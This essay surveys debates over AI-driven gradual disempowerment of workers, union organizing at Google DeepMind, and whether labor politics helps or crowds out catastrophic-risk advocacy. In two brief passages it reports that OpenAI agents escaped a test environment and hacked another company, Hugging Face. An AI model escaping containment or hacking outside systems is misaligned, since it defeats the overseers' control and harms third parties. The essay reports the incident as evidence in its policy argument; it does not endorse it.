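People without property can still vote, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the safeguards against this kind of disempowerment will be political. People can also rebel. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment for including only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out resistance. Textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize. Jedlička also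 expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union might absorb the shock better than the United States because it protects workers more strongly. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, describe a global and permanent loss.

This is a good objection to any claim that the decline would be smooth or inevitable. But many forms of resistance work because somebody needs the people who resist. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, where he writes that the system has to keep people around to do the work "For now. Later, it won't." Votes don't depend on a voter's economic value in the same way, but they do depend on officials and police to carry out the result. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so a state with large resource income can keep listening to its citizens. But Norway still relies on its citizens' work and taxes, and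 a fully automated state would not.

Human work might also stay valuable. A commenter on Whittlestone's post argued that the list of things people can do is open-ended, since nobody programmed computers 500 years ago, and that people using AI will find work nobody can yet imagine. Manual workers may have an advantage for a while, because *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that manual work could take longer to automate than mental work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a much more pessimistic estimate by Barnett, who puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about 33 percent within 20 years and 67 percent within a century. New kinds of work would prevent that only if AI couldn't learn them as cheaply as people can.

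Wages could rise while the labor share falls. In the economic model of *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), the average wage is highest at a labor share below the present one, so more automation would lower the labor share but raise the average wage. The paper cites official figures in which the US labor share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, before the current AI systems existed. If the model is right, workers have less reason to fear that automation will make them poorer, but they could still lose power, because in the calculation above the force of a threat to stop work depends on the labor share, not on the wage.

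### Policies to protect power as well as income

If the danger is a loss of power, basic income is at best a partial remedy. Whittlestone points out that it gives people without jobs the money they need to live but doesn't address how they would have any power.

One alternative is Whittlestone's idea of reserving certain jobs for humans. The hardship of losing a job is no reason to protect a judge more than a bookkeeper, but concern about control over society is. Judges, soldiers and the people who run power grids can stop a government or a company by refusing to cooperate. Whittlestone thinks bans on automating such jobs might also win support more easily if people believed humanity's control was at stake.

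Davidson thinks that keeping people in these jobs would be a mistake once there was strong evidence that AI was deeply aligned, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because the limits sacrifice economic value and so give firms and countries a reason to evade them. They say that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment and that aligning individual systems isn't enough. The measures they list include taxes on AI revenue, faster democratic processes and AI delegates that represent people's interests.

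Another proposal is to measure AI's share of the economy separately from labor and capital. Unemployment figures would not show a shift like the one in the example, in which everyone could still have a job. Statisticians would have to estimate AI's share, because AI systems don't draw salaries and their contribution appears in company accounts as profit or lower costs. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision.

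Davidson argues that a gradual problem can wait, because people will understand it better once it starts and will have powerful AI to help them respond. This is a reasonable argument for putting off detailed plans, but a weaker one for putting off measures that depend on leverage people have now and may lose. For example, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that governments should pass taxes on AI use while they still have a reason to look after their citizens.

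*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, October 2026) proposes to support income and build worker power together by having American labor unions and similar worker organizations run their own unemployment funds. Workers could choose one of these funds instead of the state's, and their payroll contributions would go with them. The funds, financed by employers, workers and the federal government, would pay benefits, offer retraining and help members find new jobs. Union membership has fallen from about a third of American workers in the 1950s to about a tenth, and the funds would give unions regular contact with people they now rarely reach. In a poll by the center that published the proposal, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments on both sides.

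The scheme would probably work best in a partial transition, when people lose jobs but can still find others. In the example above, payroll falls by half while the need for benefits grows, so the funds would come to depend on the federal government for money. A stronger union also can't make labor more necessary to production. It could still organize voters and bargain over how employers use AI, so the proposal has some value even if strikes lose their force.

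### The leverage of people who build AI

Researchers at AI companies are among the workers with the most leverage today. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely points out that they are hard to replace but are building systems that could replace them. If they succeed, they lose their leverage before everyone else does. A union could in principle let them refuse or slow unsafe work, and one that covered several companies could slow all those companies at once, as *Unions for AI safety?* proposes.

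The most advanced attempt is at Google DeepMind in Britain, where staff voted to unionize in May 2026. According to Lovely, they want a commitment not to build technology whose main purpose is to cause harm, an independent ethics body, and the right of each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds. They have considered "research strikes", in which staff would keep making minor updates but hold back work that would significantly improve products such as Google's Gemini models. Letters had achieved little. For example, more than 600 Google employees signed one asking the company to refuse classified military work, but Google still agreed to a Pentagon deal.

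On November 12 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot at Google DeepMind. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, while Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) gives 1,200. Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith. But according to employees who spoke to Steinhorn, management's legal position is that a union may bargain over holiday pay and hours, but not over which projects staff work on. If management is right, the unions could win the ballot and still have no formal way to bargain over the choice of projects, which matters most to their organizers.

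The staff are also mainly concerned about military use and surveillance, and it is less clear that they would organize against a dangerous model. Commenters on *Unions for AI safety?* doubt that AI workers are more cautious than their employers. Some researchers left Google for OpenAI because they found Google too slow, and many AI workers own shares that gain value when their company moves fast. The most worried workers may already have moved to companies they consider safer, and employers could learn to reject similar applicants. A union whose members are enthusiastic about AI might even lobby against regulation.

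The post's author replies that the right comparison is between a company that has to negotiate with its staff and one that doesn't, and that unions have a long record of slowing work for safety. Another commenter points out that this record mostly concerns dangers to the workers themselves. An individual right to refuse avoids some of the problem, since it can slow a project even when most staff aren't cautious, but it does little if a willing colleague takes over. Quitting is a weak substitute because it ends a worker's bargaining power and can mean giving up valuable stock, as a commenter on *what if ai safety employees unionised* points out.

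AI is also getting better at the researchers' own work. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the code the company added in September. Its engineers still have more leverage than that figure suggests, because they increasingly direct and review the work, and a project could still stall if they refused. But refusing to write code would now disrupt the company much less than it once would have. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) describes a similar loss of leverage among tech workers in general. If AI learns to direct and review research as well, companies could replace striking researchers with more computing power.

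Staff who want lasting limits therefore have reason to act soon, but promises from an employer may not be enough. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they had the leverage to demand that no military use its technology and that an ethics board govern any human-level AI it built. Lovely recounts that the board met once and that Google later supplied AI to militaries. A law would be harder than a promise for a company to abandon once it no longer needed the staff who had asked for limits.

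## Whether labor issues win allies for AI safety or crowd out catastrophic risk

A law that limits AI companies needs votes, and few voters rank extinction high among their worries about AI. Transformer's April 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field therefore has to recruit people who care about something else. That March, at most a couple of hundred people rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand an end to the AI race. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by investors and AI executives, meanwhile claimed to have raised $140 million to support the industry.

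The argument for a coalition is that fear about jobs and other present harms would bring voters and unions into the fight over AI rules, where their numbers would offset the industry's money. Limits on the most dangerous systems would then become law along with the measures the new allies came for. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that show up will shape the result. McCoy sees job loss, surveillance and data centers as symptoms of a few investors and executives gaining enormous power with nothing to check them. On that view, workers and people who fear catastrophe already have the same opponent.

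*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post by a technology entrepreneur, argues that large numbers of voters might outweigh the industry's money. Lobbying works best on technical questions that voters ignore. Once an issue can decide an election, a politician who sides with the industry may lose more votes than its donations can win back. The post's main example is Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed a campaign by a father whose daughter's death a coroner attributed partly to online content. The act went on to cover far more than that case, including AI chatbots, and Parliament has refused to repeal it.

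The post concedes that the last step, from a complaint about a present harm to rules for the most capable models, is unproven. To see how much this matters, suppose a bill on catastrophic risk alone has a 10 percent chance of becoming law, while a package that also covers jobs has a 40 percent chance. Joining the package helps only if the catastrophic risk provisions have more than a one-in-four chance of still being in it when it passes (0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25). Supporters of a coalition mostly argue that the 40 percent is realistic, while opponents mostly argue that the provisions will be dropped.

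### A ban by way of the labor movement

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, take the coalition argument much further. The two Oslo philosophers think humanity may need a lasting international ban on research into advanced AI, and they argue that mass unemployment could create enough political pressure for one. They object to other philosophers' suggestion of using AI accidents as warnings, because accidents may never come, companies can dismiss a small one as a fixable glitch, and a large one may come too late. Mass unemployment would be harder to explain away, and it would bring in unions and small businesses that ignore extinction. Sterri and Skjelbred also expect labor movements to coordinate across borders better than a small elite of safety groups could. A ban that workers demanded to protect their jobs would also protect everyone from dangerous AI.

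The plan depends on fast automation. If displacement is gradual, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for not having learned new skills. The paper therefore suggests that safety advocates might temporarily support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labor protections, taxes on AI use or a basic income. Safety advocates would be letting workers get hurt at first in order to win them as allies.

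Sterri and Skjelbred raise serious objections to their own plan. Letting people come to harm for an uncertain benefit may be wrong, although they reply that society generally permits firms to replace workers with machines. Sudden unemployment could also bring authoritarians to power, make war more likely and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. A safety group that had welcomed the layoffs would struggle to lead a workers' revolt. They imagine one set of advocates speeding up automation while another builds the alliance, but concede that the plan might be self-defeating if it became public. The plan has now been published in a journal, where any union that safety groups approach can read it.

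Another objection is that AI may become dangerous before it causes mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors want profits, so companies will have to deploy AI widely before it can threaten humanity's survival. This is less convincing after 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company while total employment in the American payroll data was still above its 2022 level. The incident was far from an extinction threat, but it shows that dangerous abilities can arrive well before the mass layoffs that the plan depends on.

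### How popular causes could take over

In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht predicted in early 2025 that jobs would dominate debate about AI, because voters notice when they or their friends lose work, it affects how they vote, and politicians are used to campaigning on it. At the White House announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion computing project, executives promised drastic changes to science and productivity, but reporters repeatedly asked about jobs. Leicht expected safety to get fewer headlines and less attention from Congress as a result. He described three options for safety advocates without choosing among them.

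| Option | Possible gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ally with threatened workers and industries | Support for slowing AI development if a backlash grows | Officials who favor technology stop listening |
| Ally with the disruptors, who want AI to transform the economy | Influence with the people now in power | The backlash hits safety policy too |
| Stay out | Access to both sides | No politician has much reason to fight for safety, and a few groups that take sides can discredit the rest |

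By September 2025 Leicht was arguing against a mass movement altogether, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He reasons that arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to mobilize many people, so organizers would have to draw on anger about jobs, inequality, the environment and technology companies. He adds that a movement needs a demand that stays the same, while useful safety policy keeps changing. For example, a limit on the computing power used to train a model may become unworkable as companies find other ways to improve their models. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could count deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht expects members to drift toward causes where they can see progress. Politicians could then satisfy them with a popular law that does nothing to reduce catastrophic risk.

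Leicht also worries about credibility. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI laws, partly, he thinks, because the public opposition looked genuine. If safety funders had organized that opposition, supporters of the freeze could have called it fake. A movement's worst members can also damage its moderate groups. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in April 2026, police arrested a man who had reportedly posted in the public chat forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack but still had to explain the connection.

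Jobs may be an especially easy issue for politicians to address without touching safety. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht finds plenty of political demand for action but no proposal that is both workable and popular. He expects politicians to fall back on familiar ideas such as tariffs or the limits on automation used at American ports. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports on a King's College London survey in which a majority of every group supported guaranteed retraining for displaced workers and a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. A government could adopt both and leave the most powerful models unregulated. But support for regulation is already broad, since two thirds of the public also wanted AI companies closely regulated even if that slowed development.

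Transformer replies that extinction already ranks last among the public's concerns about AI, so it may need a coalition to get on the agenda. This argument is stronger for public opinion than for legislation. California passed a law on catastrophic risk in 2025 without a mass movement behind it, so safety groups already have some influence over legislation that they could lose.

Leicht wants separate organizations with narrow causes and real constituencies to take up AI, and gives labor and artists' copyright as examples. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. If a group like this changes its priorities, the safety field doesn't have to change its own. McCoy also wants unions involved, so the two differ mainly over whether safety groups should be part of the same movement.

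### Is labor a second cause?

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a LessWrong essay from July 2026, offers a stricter rule. It accepts "load-bearing" politics, meaning politics the mission can't do without, such as licensing and treaties. It rejects everything else as "hobby politics", because each unrelated opinion puts off people who might otherwise have helped. The essay gives the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth and then keeps tweeting about zoning reform. Even if she were right about zoning, people would start to wonder whether she believed in the asteroid.

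The essay doesn't put jobs on either list, but its two central aims are that humanity doesn't die and isn't "fully disempowered". If the loss of work could leave people without control over society, as the theory of gradual disempowerment holds, then some labor policy directly serves the second aim. If people would keep control through votes and property, job loss is still a serious problem, but one for people outside AI safety to work on.

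Even in the first case, the rule would allow only labor policies that protect people's power, such as reserving certain jobs for humans or preserving workers' ability to strike. A safety group that follows the rule would support those policies and leave wage insurance and retraining to unions and economists.

The rule could also allow a purely tactical alliance if no safety law can pass without unions. The essay's argument probably weighs against this. It draws its main lesson from climate change, which became a cause of the left even though campaigners presented it as a threat to everyone. The essay attributes this to industries that spent decades giving the cause that image, and to activists who helped them by taking positions on every other issue. A commenter objects that this is too simple, noting that almost half of the prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support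 action on climate. Job loss may divide the parties less than most labor issues do, since Barack Obama and Steve Bannon, as Leicht notes, have both predicted it will be a major political topic. But unions and taxes on automation already have partisan associations in the United States.

### What moves people to act

Surveys find that many people worry about AI and jobs, but campaigners also need to know who will act on that worry. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. Each participant read about one harm from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harm scored 100 on an index of this willingness, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

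The post doesn't explain how the Lab calculated these scores. The top score is 100, which suggests that the index compares each harm with the most effective one. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act. In its earlier funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab planned to measure both what people said they would do and actions such as signing a petition. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post doesn't break that figure down by harm.

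In the trial, people were more likely to act when they felt angry, when the harm was happening now, and when it affected others they cared about. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This helps explain the middling score for job loss. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found in focus groups that people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Sterri and Skjelbred predicted the same reaction to gradual displacement. If most of the damage comes from hiring that never happens, as the payroll data suggest, a rejected applicant may not know that AI was involved. A data center, by contrast, gives people an identifiable opponent and a local decision to fight. The post contrasts the roughly 300 people at PauseAI's biggest protest with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition in a small Pennsylvania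 town and stopped a data center.

Job loss did better in an American test. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 people to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked first on average, those about children also scored high, and those about existential risk came last. This method ranks messages against one another, so one will come first even if none of them would get anyone to act. The test also left out environmental harm, which came first in Britain. Both studies put job loss well ahead of extinction, so they disagree less than they seem to.

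In the American test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and worked best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The debate over jobs tends to miss that a safety group wanting a more concrete message than extinction could talk about AI-assisted weapons, which are already a safety concern.

Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper's findings support a strategy it already favors, mobilizing the public around everyday harms. In a June 2025 Seismic survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57 percent were worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships, but people ranked AI itself below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. Accounts conflict on whether concern about extreme risk is falling. The forum post, citing Seismic, reports that concern about losing control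 of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues, citing Seismic and a British government survey, report that concern held steady at about 60 percent. The figures may come from different questions, and they don't show that warnings about extinction have backfired.

Campaigners may not have to choose between labor issues and catastrophic risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. One story appealed to all four groups. It began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that escaped and hacked Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. This is encouraging for a coalition, but focus groups are small, and people who like the whole story may still care only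 about its first part. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe don't reduce concern about present harms. Testing the coalition argument would require checking whether people who join because of their jobs go on to support limits on the most powerful models.

### What happened to the safety provisions

The clearest attempt to use a union's support for a bill on catastrophic risk was the 2024 campaign for California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for dangerous abilities. Safety advocates won the backing of SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, and the legislature passed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, the same month he signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA had supported to protect performers from digital copies of themselves. Despite the union's backing for SB 1047, Newsom could satisfy it on its own issue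 and still reject the safety bill.

The next year went better for AI safety, partly because groups with other causes helped to oppose a freeze on state AI regulation, which the Senate voted down. California then passed a law on companion chatbots and, separately, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. SB 53 was weaker than the vetoed bill and didn't require testing before release. Still, a broad alliance had helped catastrophic-risk rules by defending states' right to make them, and it didn't have to fit every cause into one bill.

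Alliances have since become more formal. IPPR, a British think tank, sees a growing anti-AI coalition whose concerns include extreme risks, copyright and children's safety. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a group concerned with present harms, brought equal numbers to the London march of about 300 people. In the United States, unions and safety groups both signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. It covers jobs and calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The demand about catastrophe survived in the declaration, which could include everyone's demands, but legislators have to choose which to drop.

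Sanders shows how concern about economic power can lead a politician to take up catastrophic risk. He has spent his career attacking billionaires' influence, and in February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction risk. In September he and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligent AI. Catastrophic risk is the bill's main subject, so it has not been crowded out by other causes here. But the bill has not become law, and the current Congress ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

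Unions want different things from AI. Data centers provide work for the building trades, while more than 800 community groups in 49 states are organizing against the centers. A safety campaign that addressed both jobs and data centers, as the story in the focus groups did, would win over some workers but threaten the jobs of others.

In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million academy to train teachers in using AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union hopes to gain some influence over how schools adopt AI, and the funding gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Actors and writers, whose work AI can imitate, have more to gain from limits on the models themselves. Safety groups looking for labor allies will have to choose among unions, and the groups' position on data centers will partly determine which ones they can work with.
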